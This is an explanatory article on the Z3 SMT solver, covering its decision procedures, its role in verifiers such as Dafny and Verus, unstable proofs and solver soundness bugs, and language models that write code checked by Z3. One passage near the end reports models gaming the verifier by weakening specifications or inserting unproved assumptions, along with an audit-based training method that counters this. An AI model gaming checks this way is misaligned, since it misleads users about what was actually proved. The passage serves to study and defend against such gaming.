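# The Z3 SMT solver: automated reasoning in software verification and in proposals for provably safe AI

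## What Z3 decides, and how it does so

Z3 is a computer program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formula may concern whole numbers, real numbers, machine words, arrays or text. Z3 finds values that make the formula true, shows that none exist, or stops without an answer. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner designed it at Microsoft Research, where Christoph Wintersteiger also contributed substantially. Z3 mostly runs inside other software, especially tools that look for errors in programs or prove that there are none. Some AI safety researchers now hope to use similar tools to prove AI systems safe.

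### Origins and releases

Z3's designers recall in Microsoft Research's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover* that work on it began in 2006 with two uses in mind. One was program verification, which means proving that code meets a specification (a precise statement of what the code must or must never do). The other was dynamic symbolic execution, a way of generating tests.

The tutorial *SMT Solvers in Program Analysis and Verification* (Bjørner and de Moura, 2008) shows the second use with Pex, a Microsoft test generator, and a list whose constructor takes a capacity c. Pex runs the code with c = 0 and records the condition that held at each branch: c is not negative, and c equals 0. It then negates the last condition and passes Z3 the formula "c is not negative and c is not 0". Z3 returns c = 1, which sends the program down a new path. For a second query, "c is negative", Z3 returns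 c = −1, which leads to the branch that throws an exception. Each new path requires a query, so tools like this need a fast solver that they can call directly.

In 2007, industrial verification tools relied on engines for pure true-or-false logic. In *SMT@Microsoft*, de Moura and Bjørner (2007) argued that some problems are more natural to state with built-in arithmetic and arrays, and they expected solvers that supported these to provide more automation.

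The first version of Z3 came out in 2007, and the first tools to use it were the program verifier Boogie, the security tester SAGE, and Pex, according to de Moura, Bjørner and Wintersteiger (2016). De Moura and Bjørner presented Z3 in a four-page conference paper in 2008, which had been cited more than 5,000 times by 2019. The source code was first released publicly on 2 October 2012, according to Z3's *RELEASE NOTES*. Microsoft Research's GitHub repository, *Z3Prover/z3*, dates from 26 March 2015 and carries the permissive MIT licence.

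Z3 won the 2015 Programming Languages Software Award from SIGPLAN, the programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery. It received a Test of Time Award from ETAPS, a European federation of software conferences, in 2018, and Bjørner and de Moura received the Herbrand Award for contributions to automated reasoning in 2019. The Z3 Theorem Prover Project published version 5.0.0 of the Python package on 17 July 2026 and the latest version, 5.4.1, on 11 November 2026. Version 5.0.0 added a solver for finite sets and extended the work on polynomial arithmetic. Its release notes also list fixes for several soundness bugs, which can cause a solver to give a wrong answer.

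### Satisfiability, theories and three answers

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. In the simplest case, the variables can only be true or false, and deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is called the SAT problem. For example, "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable because it is true when p is false and q is true.

Most questions about software also involve numbers and data structures. A theory fixes the meaning of the symbols used for these, so that + is addition and ≤ is the usual order. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether some values make a formula true under these meanings.

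*Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) uses a scheduling problem to show how logic and arithmetic mix. Three jobs must each pass through machine 1 and then machine 2, and everything must finish within eight time units. Job 1 needs two units on machine 1, so its second task must start at least two units after its first, which is an inequality. Two jobs cannot occupy a machine at once, and expressing that takes an "or". Job 2 needs three units on machine 1, so either job 1 starts there at least three units after job 2, or job 2 starts at least two units after job 1. The formula is satisfiable. In one solution, jobs 3, 2 and 1 start on machine 1 at times 0, 2 and 5, and the last task ends at 8.

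Z3 gives one of three answers for such a formula. "Sat" means that some values make the formula true, and Z3 can return those values as a model. "Unsat" means that no such values exist. Z3 answers "unknown" when it cannot determine which of the two holds, as *Getting Started with Z3* explains.

To prove that a claim holds for all values, a tool gives Z3 the claim's negation. If Z3 answers "unsat", no values satisfy the negation, so the claim is proved. For example, the claim "if count equals old, then count + 1 does not equal old" is proved because its negation, "count equals old and count + 1 equals old", is unsat. The claim "if count differs from old, then count + 1 equals old" is false. Its negation is sat, and the model, say count = 5 and old = 0, is a counterexample that a programmer can inspect. If the answer is "unknown", the claim is neither proved nor refuted.

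A solver such as Z3 searches for the answer automatically, and its users ordinarily trust the entire solver, which is a large program. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or another program supplies the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step.

### The main loop

Z3's default engine runs a procedure called CDCL(T), which combines conflict-driven clause learning with a theory T. A SAT solver treats each basic statement, such as x > 2, as a bare true-or-false variable and searches for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. A theory solver interprets the statements and determines whether any numbers fit all the truth values that the SAT solver has assigned.

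A formula with n true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, too many to try one by one when n is large. CDCL(T) avoids most of them because each time an assignment fails, it adds a new clause (a condition of the form "this or that") that also rules out other assignments that would fail for the same reason.

Take four conditions that must all hold:

(x > 2 or y > 2), x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1, x + y < 3

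Following the rules that Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, in *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, set out, a run can go like this:

1. The solver propagates. The last three conditions contain no "or", so each of them has to be true. The arithmetic solver finds no problem so far, since x = 1 and y = 1 fit all three.
2. The solver decides. Nothing settles which half of the first condition holds, so it picks x > 2 and sets it to true.
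3. The theory solver checks the result. From x > 2 and y ≥ 1 it follows that x + y > 3, which contradicts x + y < 3.
4. The solver learns. By arithmetic alone, x > 2, y ≥ 1 and x + y < 3 can never hold together. The last two are fixed, so the new clause shrinks to "not x > 2".
5. The solver backtracks. It withdraws its decision and sets x > 2 to false, as the new clause requires.
6. The first condition now forces y > 2. Together with x ≥ 1 this gives x + y > 3, a second conflict. No decision remains to withdraw, and the answer is unsat.

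Without the condition x ≥ 1, the run is the same until y > 2 becomes true. This time the arithmetic solver finds numbers that fit, such as x = −1 and y = 3, and Z3 returns sat.

The theory solver can also infer truth values before a conflict occurs, which Bjørner and colleagues call theory propagation. The constraints y ≥ 1 and x + y < 3 imply x < 2, so the arithmetic solver could have set x > 2 to false at the start and prevented a wrong decision in the search.

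A learned clause excludes more when the theory solver leaves irrelevant conditions out of its explanation of a conflict. The condition x ≥ 1 played no part in the first conflict above, and a clause that included it would have excluded less. In the scheduling problem, the explanation comes from a graph. Every condition limits the difference between two times, and t − s ≤ c becomes an arrow from s to t with length c. The conditions contradict each other exactly when some closed loop of arrows has a negative total length. De Moura and Bjørner show a loop of five arrows with total length −2, which represents four tasks in sequence that need ten time units when only eight are available. The five conditions in the loop fully explain the conflict, so the learned clause can leave out all the others.

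A formula without quantifiers has finitely many basic statements, so the solver can learn only finitely many clauses about them. If the theory solver always gives a definite answer, the loop ends. The loop may still take a very long time, because SAT is NP-complete and nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. In practice, SAT solvers could handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables by 2011.

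### The theory solvers and what they share

For linear arithmetic, meaning sums and comparisons without products of variables, Z3 uses a version of the simplex method, a standard optimisation technique. It calculates with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. When variables must be whole numbers, Z3 first tries quicker tests. For example, it can determine from the coefficients alone that 5 + 3(y + 2z) = 0 has no whole-number solution, because 3 does not divide 5. If simplex then gives x the value ½, Z3 splits the problem into the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1.

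Z3 has a separate solver for equality and free functions, which are functions known only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. The solver uses congruence closure, which groups equal expressions and merges groups as new equalities follow. Bjørner and colleagues give the example of the conditions a = f(f(a)), a = f(f(f(a))) and a ≠ f(a). The first two put a, f(f(a)) and f(f(f(a))) in one group. Since a equals f(f(a)), applying f to both shows that f(a) equals f(f(f(a))), so f(a) joins the group too. This makes a equal to f(a), which contradicts the third condition, so the answer is unsat. Z3 reduces arrays to the same kind of reasoning. After v is written at position i of an array, reading position j gives v if i = j, and the old content of j otherwise.

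Unlike mathematical integers, machine integers have a fixed number of bits and wrap around when they overflow. This causes a classic bug in binary search, where the program computes (low + high)/2 to find the middle of a range. If low and high are both 2³⁰, a 32-bit sum wraps around to −2³¹, and the program reads the array at a negative position. A solver that modelled these variables as mathematical integers would miss the bug.

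For machine integers, Z3 uses bit-blasting, which replaces each integer with one true-or-false variable per bit and each operation with the logic of the corresponding circuit. For example, when two-bit numbers x and y are added, the low bit of the sum is true if exactly one of their low bits is true, and there is a carry if both are. The high bit of the sum is true if one or all three of the carry and the two high bits are true. The SAT solver then looks for values of the variables that satisfy the resulting formula. These formulas can be large, and Bjørner and colleagues report that blockchain programs, which use 256-bit words, strain this approach.

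Real formulas mix all of these. One example from the 2007 slides is the claim that if x + 2 = y, then

f(read(write(a, x, 3), y − 2)) = f(y − x + 1)

Here write(a, x, 3) is the array a with 3 stored at position x. To prove the claim, Z3 assumes that x + 2 = y and that the two sides differ. The arithmetic solver derives y − 2 = x and y − x + 1 = 3. From the first equality, the array solver deduces that the program reads the position it has just written, so the value read is 3. Both sides are then f applied to 3, so congruence closure makes them equal and the negated claim is unsat. The solvers exchanged only equalities, so none of them had to handle another's theory.

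Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published this combination method in 1979. It requires that the theories share no symbol except equality and that their models meet a technical condition on size. It is also slow for some theories. If x is a whole number between 1 and 2, then x = 1 or x = 2, but neither equality follows by itself, so the solver has to guess. One remedy is to create a true-or-false variable for every possible equality between shared variables, but most of these turn out to be useless. Z3 considers only the equalities that hold in the current candidate model, which is the set of values it is trying at that moment. Microsoft Research describes this use of models as the key insight behind Z3 and credits the techniques that grew out of it with speedups of orders of magnitude.

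### Quantifiers

Program verifiers also need statements about all values of a variable. For example, "the array is sorted" means that for all positions i and j, a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever i ≤ j. A statement like this stands for infinitely many ordinary ones, and Z3 has to find the few it needs for a proof.

E-matching selects instances of a quantified rule by pattern. *Quantifiers*, a set of slides by Dutertre and de Moura, gives an example with the rule "for all x, f(g(x)) = x", the pattern f(g(x)), and the conditions a = g(b), b = c and f(a) ≠ c. None of these conditions contains an expression of the form f(g(…)), but f(a) matches the pattern with x = b because a equals g(b). Z3 therefore adds the instance f(g(b)) = b, which implies f(a) = b = c and contradicts f(a) ≠ c.

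The method can fail even with this same rule. Suppose g(a) = c, g(b) = c and a ≠ b. These conditions contradict the rule, since a = f(g(a)) = f(c) = f(g(b)) = b. But no expression outside the rule begins with f, so the pattern never matches and Z3 misses the contradiction. With the looser pattern g(x), Z3 would find it, but it would also generate more instances, and the number of matches can grow exponentially. In a verifier, a missed contradiction causes a false alarm about a correct program.

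E-matching remains in use because formulas generated from programs are large but need only shallow reasoning. Dutertre and de Moura report that E-matching regularly handles formulas larger than five megabytes. Bjørner (2025) explains in *Quantified Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that Z3 keeps E-matching fast by compiling the patterns into short instruction sequences and sharing instructions between similar patterns.

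In model-based instantiation, Z3 finds a candidate model for the statements without quantifiers, then tests whether the quantified statements hold in it. For example, a formula might combine "for all x, f(x) < 0" with f(a) = 1 and f(b) = −1. A candidate might set a = 2 and b = 3, and let f return 1 for the input 2 and −1 for everything else. Z3 then looks for an input at which f is not negative, and finds 2. Since a has the value 2, it adds the instance f(a) < 0. That contradicts f(a) = 1, so the answer is unsat. If Z3 had found no such input, the candidate would have been a model of the whole formula and the answer would have been sat. E-matching alone cannot answer sat, because it only finds contradictions. Model-based instantiation is slower, and Z3 uses the two together.

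### Why "unknown" is unavoidable

No improvement in these methods can remove the answer "unknown" altogether. For pure logic with quantifiers and free functions, a systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. Once whole-number arithmetic is added, no search is guaranteed to find every contradiction. Dutertre and de Moura give an example with three conditions: for all x, f(x) < f(f(x)); for all x, f(x) < a; and 1 < f(0). The first requires an endless rising sequence of whole numbers, f(0) < f(f(0)) and so on, while the second keeps the whole sequence below a, which is impossible. Yet any finite number of instances can be satisfied by making a large enough, so adding instances never reaches the contradiction.

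A cleverer argument settles this case, but no algorithm settles every such case. A solver that never gives a wrong answer must therefore run forever on some formulas or return "unknown". Multiplication causes the same problem even without quantifiers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

Many restricted classes of formulas, called fragments, are decidable, which means that some procedure always reaches the right answer. The main ones for Z3 are these:

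| Fragment | What the formulas may contain | Why a procedure exists |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier-free formulas | Linear arithmetic, arrays, machine integers and free functions | There are finitely many basic statements, and the theory solvers decide each combination |
| Effectively propositional logic | "There exist … such that for all …", with predicates but no functions | Only the named constants need testing: n constants and m variables give at most nᵐ instances |
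| Quantified machine integers | "For all" over integers of fixed width, with free functions | Every variable has finitely many values |
| Array property fragment | "For all" over array positions, in limited comparisons such as sortedness | A finite set of positions, computed from the formula, is enough |
| Quantified linear arithmetic | "For all" over sums and comparisons, without free functions | An equivalent formula without quantifiers always exists |
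| Polynomials over the real numbers | Sums and products of real variables | An algebraic method divides the space of values into finitely many regions |

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. For machine integers, the worst-case running time grows at least exponentially with the size of the formula, and a solver that reaches its time limit leaves the question unanswered. The choice of method can greatly affect the running time. Z3 lets users build their own strategies from its simplification and solving steps, and de Moura and colleagues mention one case that went from timing out to finishing in 0.05 seconds.

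Z3 also has specialised engines for problems that the main loop handles poorly. NLSAT decides polynomial constraints over the real numbers. To reduce computation, it applies the algebraic method in the last row of the table only to the parts of a formula that are in conflict. Spacer works on constrained Horn clauses, which are implications that contain unknown predicates. It searches for definitions of those predicates that make every implication true.

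## From 2008: proving programs correct with Z3

A programmer annotates code with a specification, and a program verifier such as Dafny uses both to generate formulas called verification conditions. The verifier then passes the negation of each formula to Z3. If Z3 returns "unsat" for all of them, the program meets its specification.

### From annotated code to formulas

A function's specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it returns. The midpoint line of binary search can serve as an example:

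mid = (lo + hi) / 2

Suppose the precondition is 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi and the postcondition is lo ≤ mid ≤ hi. The verification condition is that the postcondition follows from the precondition and this line of code, whatever the values of lo and hi. Its negation has three parts:

0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, mid = (lo + hi) / 2, (mid < lo or mid > hi)

Over mathematical integers, with division rounding down, no values satisfy the constraints. The sum lies between 2·lo and 2·hi, so half of it lies between lo and hi. Z3 returns "unsat", which proves the claim.

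The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so the overflow bug described earlier can occur. If lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the sum wraps around to −794,967,296 and mid becomes −397,483,648. When the formula describes 32-bit integers, Z3 returns "sat" and a counterexample of this kind. A proof covers only the model of the program that the verifier used, so the proof over mathematical integers does not show that the code is correct with 32-bit integers.

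Programmers repair the line by writing lo + (hi − lo) / 2. With the same values, hi − lo is 500,000,000 and mid is 1,750,000,000. Since neither lo nor hi is negative, the difference cannot exceed hi, and nothing overflows. Without the precondition, lo could be −2,000,000,000 and hi 2,000,000,000. The difference would then overflow, and mid would be −2,147,483,648, which is below lo. Verus, a verifier for Rust, catches such errors by generating a further condition that each operation on machine integers stays in range.

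Loops need more help from the programmer, because a formula cannot spell out every pass when the number of passes is unknown. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, give an example in Verus. A function goes through a list a and returns a number ub that is at least as large as every element. It starts with ub = 0, and at each position i it sets ub to a[i] if a[i] is larger. The invariant is that a[j] ≤ ub for every position j before i. Verus generates three conditions, each as a separate query:

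1. The invariant is true on entry. At i = 0 there are no earlier positions, so there is nothing to violate it.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. If it is true for the positions before i, it must be true for the positions before i + 1 once the pass is over.
3. The invariant is strong enough at exit. When i reaches the end of the list, the invariant covers every element, which is the postcondition.

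To prove the second condition, Z3 assumes the opposite, that after the pass some element a[j] with j ≤ i is larger than the new ub. If j < i, a[j] was at most the old ub by the invariant, and the pass never lowers ub. If j = i, the pass has just made ub at least a[i]. Both cases contradict the assumption, so Z3 returns "unsat". The real query is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds many axioms about lists and other standard constructs.

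An invariant can be true but too weak to imply the postcondition. For example, "ub ≥ 0" is true on entry and after every pass. The postcondition is also weak, because a function that always returned 2,147,483,647 would satisfy it. Z3 cannot check whether such a function is what the programmer wanted.

When one function calls another, the verifier uses only the called function's specification. It must prove that the precondition holds at the call, and can then assume the postcondition. Each function therefore produces its own queries, which need not get larger as the program grows.

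### Tests, proofs and access policies

Microsoft's security tester SAGE uses Z3 to find bugs instead of proving their absence. Like Pex, it derives new tests by negating the conditions recorded during a run. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar explain in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* that it starts from a well-formed input. In *Whitebox Fuzzing*, Molnar gives the example of a program with an error that appears only if x + 3 = 13. A random 32-bit x has one chance in 2³² of triggering it, whereas SAGE can obtain x = 10 from the solver after one run with x = 5.

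SAGE found one-third of the bugs that Microsoft discovered by feeding altered files to programs during the development of Windows 7 (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2013, *Billions and Billions of Constraints*). By 2013 it had run for more than 500 machine-years on hundreds of Windows applications, and several Microsoft products were using the technique. Researchers still study queries from KLEE, a similar tool. Z3 solved a random sample of symbolic-execution queries in about a second on average (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026, *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*). A solver error does limited harm in this kind of testing, because the tester runs the program on each new input and sees whether it fails.

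Deductive verifiers aim to prove programs correct. Dafny translates programs into Boogie, an intermediate language whose verifier generates the verification conditions. Amazon Web Services maintains Dafny, and Microsoft Research maintains F*, a verifier known for cryptographic code such as the EverCrypt library. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) gives the sizes of several finished projects. VeriBetrKV, a storage system in Dafny, has 44,000 lines of source and produces 5,325 queries. DICE*, an F* implementation of an industry standard for checking a device's software as it starts, has 25,000 lines and produces 1,536 queries.

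Shah and colleagues assembled 6,662 queries for Verus, 4,086 of them from four recent projects. Industry and academia were using all three verifiers in 2026, and the verifiers' encodings and settings still suited Z3 better than any other solver.

Amazon's Zelkova checks cloud access policies, which are rules about who may read or change which data. To test whether a policy keeps some data private, Zelkova translates it into a formula and looks for a request from an outsider that the policy would allow. A result of "unsat" means no such request exists, while a model is an example of one. Solvers differ widely in speed on the text patterns that policies contain, so Zelkova runs several, including Z3, on the same formula. Amazon offers these checks to its cloud customers through a service called IAM Access Analyzer.

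### Timeouts and unstable proofs

Z3 can run out of time on a correct program. Most projects in the Mariposa study used time limits below 30 seconds, because developers wait for the answer while they work. After a timeout, the developer has to find out whether the code is wrong or the solver needs a hint, such as an intermediate assertion. Z3 solved 99.8% of the Verus queries within 60 seconds, but these came from finished projects, and as Shah and colleagues point out, developers rewrite any query that Z3 cannot solve before they complete a project.

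A proof that has succeeded can also fail later, after an edit that leaves the meaning unchanged, such as renaming a variable. Z3 then returns "unknown" or times out instead of returning "unsat", and the proof is called unstable. Zhou and colleagues tested 17,043 queries from six projects for instability. For each query, they made 60 variants by reordering its conditions, 60 by renaming its symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. Roughly, a query counted as stable if Z3 proved at least 95% of its variants within 60 seconds, as unsolvable if it proved fewer than 5%, and as unstable in between. With the newest Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable.

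| Project | Verifier | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, a security hypervisor | Dafny | 2,054 | 5.0% |
| Komodo, partial rewrite | Serval | 773 | 0.5% |
| VeriBetrKV | Dafny | 5,325 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV, with a different treatment of memory | Dafny | 5,600 | 3.1% |
| DICE* | F* | 1,536 | 0.8% |
| vWasm, a compiler that isolates web code | F* | 1,755 | 0.2% |

These shares are small, but for VeriBetrKV 2.9% means 155 proofs that could fail after a harmless edit. Extending the time limit to 150 seconds hardly changed the share of unstable queries in the two projects that Zhou and colleagues tested. Simpler logic may help. Serval accepts only code whose formulas stay in a decidable fragment, and its version of Komodo was far more stable, even when the comparison excluded the largest feature missing from that version. vWasm's developers obtained their result by turning off nonlinear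 arithmetic, using few quantifiers and choosing the patterns for E-matching by hand.

Upgrading Z3 can make stable queries unstable. This happened to 285 queries between two versions released in 2019 and 2020. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of them to two small changes out of 1,453, both of which affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or". Z3's developers have since merged a fix. In 2023, F* was still using the 2019 version.

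In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant context, meaning facts that a proof does not need. Their tool, Shake, filters out such context and reduced instability on the Mariposa queries by 29% with Z3.

In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues present a later tool that compares a failing variant of a query with one that succeeds, and looks for quantified statements that Z3 instantiated too often or too rarely. The tool repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects. In one Verus proof, a function from an unrelated library caused the instability, and hiding its definition made the proof stable.

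Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, suggest that the instability developers meet is often a fixable engineering problem. They later found and fixed one such problem in Z3 itself. E-matching can generate instances without end, so Z3 assigns each expression a depth and stops at a limit. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, show how this can go wrong with the conditions f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0, a limit of 3, and two rules that are true for all x:

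- f(x + 1) > f(x), which adds 1 to the depth
- f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x), which adds 3, because it creates more new expressions

Z3 needs the instance f(3) > f(2) to find the contradiction. It can reach f(2) at depth 2 by using the first rule twice, or at depth 3 by using the second rule once. Z3 answers "unsat" if it continues from depth 2, but "unknown" if it continues from depth 3, because the next step then exceeds the limit. So the answer depends on which rule Z3 happens to use first.

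Since version 5.0, Z3 has included a method that tracks the smallest depth found for equivalent expressions. Cebeci and colleagues tested it on 55 queries from the Mariposa set, with 100 variants of each. The number of queries that gave "unsat" for some variants and "unknown" for others fell from 27 to 4, and "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29. This supports the conjecture for one kind of instability, but timeouts, the more frequent failure in this set, fell only from 1,813 to 1,779 out of 5,500 runs.

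Instability also varies with the kind of problem. Evans and colleagues studied bounded model checking, which searches for errors in a finite model of a program. When they changed only the order of the conditions, Z3 was unstable on 8% of random queries and 29% of hard ones. Their definition of instability differs from Mariposa's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied the Mariposa tool to Verus queries and found all 363 stable in one project and 1,458 of 1,472 stable in another.

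### Wrong answers from the solver

Unlike unstable proofs, which only waste time, a soundness bug in the solver can make a verifier accept a false claim. If Z3 returns "unsat" for a formula that has a solution, the verifier reports a false claim as proved.

Researchers look for such bugs by fuzzing, or running a solver on large numbers of generated formulas. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes OpFuzz, which takes an existing formula, replaces an operator with another of a compatible type, and compares the results from two solvers. One formula it produced contained a division by zero. The SMT standard lets such a term take any value, so the formula was satisfiable, but Z3 returned "unsat".

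In a year of testing with OpFuzz, developers confirmed 157 soundness bugs in Z3 and 27 in CVC4, the predecessor of the solver cvc5. Most of the Z3 bugs were in reasoning about text and nonlinear arithmetic, though ten concerned machine integers. OpFuzz is designed to produce unusual formulas, so these counts do not measure how often Z3 gives wrong answers in practice.

Recent testing campaigns have found fewer soundness bugs, but they used different methods and covered different periods. *Once4All* (2025) reports 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, most of them crashes and four soundness bugs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) introduces the Typos fuzzer, which found 18 confirmed new bugs of all kinds in Z3 in six months. The paper reports that Z3's developers had fixed ten of them. In one case, Z3 wrongly returned "sat" for a formula that required the product of two whole numbers to be 6.95232.

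The release notes for Z3 5.0.0 list fixes for six soundness problems. Two affected optimisation, where Z3 looks for the best solution instead of any solution, and two affected text and regular expressions. The other two were simplifications that wrongly removed variables, one under quantifiers and one across the definitions of recursive functions. Verifiers depend heavily on quantifiers, so the quantifier problem is closest to their everyday use.

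### How much code a proof relies on

The simplest protection is to use a second solver, so that a false claim gets through only if both solvers make a mistake on the same formula. The verifier must wait for both answers, since taking whichever arrives first adds speed but no assurance. Queries written for Z3 also suit other solvers poorly. In tests by Shah and colleagues, cvc5 solved 95.3% of the recent Verus queries within 60 seconds but only 69.8% of the Dafny queries, so a Dafny user would often have no second result to compare.

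Alternatively, the solver can write a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check. Take the conditions from the account of Z3's main loop: (x > 2 or y > 2), x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1, x + y < 3. A certificate could list two facts of arithmetic:

- x > 2, y ≥ 1 and x + y < 3 cannot all be true.
- y > 2, x ≥ 1 and x + y < 3 cannot all be true.

The first fact rules out x > 2 and the second rules out y > 2, which contradicts the first condition. The checker confirms both facts and the final step, regardless of how the solver found them.

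Z3 can produce proofs in its own format, but their steps are large and the format does not cover all of Z3's theories. Producing proofs can also slow Z3 down. With proofs turned on, the share of Dafny queries it solved within 60 seconds fell from 98.0% to 66.5%, although the share of F* queries barely changed. Shah and colleagues report that program verifiers do not check solver proofs. A Dafny user therefore normally relies on all of Z3 being correct.

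Sundance, the new solver that Shah and colleagues built for verifiers, writes a certificate for every "unsat" answer. It supports only the features that most verification queries need, so it lacks machine integers and nonlinear arithmetic. It solved 90.2% of the recent Verus queries and 73.7% of the Dafny queries within 60 seconds. A separate program checked the certificate for every "unsat" answer in the evaluation, and all the checks succeeded except one that ran out of time. The checker can call other SMT solvers to confirm arithmetic facts, which means trusting some large programs again.

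The strictest option is to replay the solver's proof in a proof assistant. Some tools check cvc5's proofs with a checker written in Lean. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) used Lean to check proofs from a small solver for equality and free functions, written by a language model. Lean certified 285 results and found no wrong proofs, but nearly 3,900 attempts failed, mostly because Lean's automatic tools got stuck or ran out of time. They note that Lean is not particularly suited to this task.

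The options differ greatly in how much solver code a user has to trust:

| Arrangement | Code that could let a false claim through |
|---|---|
| Z3 alone | 519,367 lines |
| cvc5 alone | 358,294 lines |
| Z3 and cvc5 must agree | Both programs, but only if both err on the same formula |
| Sundance alone | 13,612 lines, plus a separate SAT solver |
| Solver with a checked certificate | The checker and any solver it calls |
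| Every step replayed in a proof assistant | The kernel and the translation of the formula |

In every row, the user also relies on the verifier that turned the program into formulas and on whatever the programmer told it to assume. Suppose a programmer has specified a search function but not yet written it, and its postcondition is that the result is a position strictly between start and end. If a caller passes end = start + 1, no such position exists. The verifier still assumes the postcondition after the call, so its assumptions contradict each other and any claim follows from them. Z3 then correctly answers "unsat" for every later condition, and a checker would accept each certificate, even if the caller's code is wrong.

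## From 2022: language models write, Z3 checks

Much of the effort in verification goes into writing the specification, the loop invariants and the hints that help Z3 find a proof. Language models can write all of these, and a solver can catch some of their mistakes. Since about 2022, researchers have mostly combined the two in one of two ways. Either a model translates a question into constraints and a solver finds the answer, or a model writes a program with its invariants and a verifier such as Dafny sends the verification conditions to Z3.

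### Questions and policies as constraints

Suppose a company grants parental leave to employees who have worked there for at least 12 months and work full time. A part-time employee with 14 months' service asks a chatbot about leave, and the chatbot replies that she is eligible. A check of this reply can go like this:

1. A language model translates the policy into a rule: "eligible" is true exactly when months ≥ 12 and "full-time" is true.
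2. It translates the employee's situation into facts: months = 14, and "full-time" is false.
3. It translates the chatbot's reply into a claim: "eligible" is true.
4. The solver looks for values that satisfy the rule, the facts and the claim together. The answer is "unsat", so the reply contradicts the policy.
5. The chatbot receives this result and corrects its reply.

To confirm a claim, the solver tests its negation in a second query. If both queries are satisfiable, the policy and the facts neither prove nor disprove the claim, as would happen if the employee had not mentioned her hours.

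Now suppose the model writes "or" instead of "and" in the first step. Fourteen months are then enough, and the solver proves the employee is eligible. The formula does not express the company's policy, but a proof certificate would not reveal the mistake, because the proof is correct for the formula the solver received.

SatLM (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind and used Z3. Its language model stated only the constraints of a problem, whereas in the main rival approach the model wrote a program that calculated the answer step by step. SatLM did 23% better than that approach on a hard subset of school arithmetic problems. Logic-LM (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) chose between several solvers and used Z3 for puzzles from a law school admission test. When a solver could not process a translation, Logic-LM returned the error message to the model for another attempt.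 Such messages expose malformed formulas but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning.

In August 2025, Amazon Web Services released Automated Reasoning checks, a paid service that runs this kind of check for companies with chatbots. A language model drafts the rules from a document such as a staff handbook, and a person can review and test them before use. The rules are in SMT-LIB, an input language that Z3, cvc5 and other solvers share. Besides "valid" and "invalid", the service can report that a claim depends on missing facts, or that the statements contradict each other.

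The service can also translate the same text several times and compare the results. A solver compares two translations by searching for values on which they differ. For the "and" and "or" versions of the leave rule, it would find an employee with 14 months' service and part-time hours. Comparing translations catches occasional slips, but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99%. Bayless and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and report that more than 99% of the claims it approved were valid. This measure counts only false approvals, so a system that often declined to approve valid claims could still score well.

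### Writing code until the verifier accepts it

In the second pairing, the model's work is closer to a programmer's. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, divides the work into the implementation, the specification, and material for the proof, such as invariants and assertions that guide the solver. Often a person supplies the specification and the model writes the rest. The loop then runs as follows:

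1. The model writes the code and its invariants.
2. Dafny or Verus generates the verification conditions, and Z3 tries to prove each one.
3. If a proof fails, the verifier reports which condition failed and on which line.
4. The model reads the report, edits its work and submits it again, until every proof succeeds or it runs out of attempts.

For the earlier function that returns an upper bound ub for a list, a model might start with the invariant "ub ≥ 0", which is true but too weak. The error report lists the postcondition as unproved, and the model can then try a stronger invariant.

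A model can also get a program accepted without proving what it was asked to prove, by weakening the specification or inserting a statement that makes the verifier assume the claim. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training method that guards against both. An automatic audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for unproved assumptions, and the model loses reward if its submission fails the audit. In the runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, audit failures fell to near zero on tasks from the DafnyBench benchmark.

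In 2024, Loughridge and colleagues published DafnyBench, a benchmark of more than 750 verified Dafny programs with their hints removed. A model must restore enough of the hints for Dafny to verify each program again. The best model at the time succeeded on 68% of the programs. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also proposes using proofs to make AI systems safe, was a co-author.

Tegmark was also an author of *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025), which sets a harder task. A model receives only a formal specification and has to write both the code and the proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages:

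| Language | How it checks proofs | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | SMT solver | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | SMT solver | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | Kernel | 7,141 | 27% |

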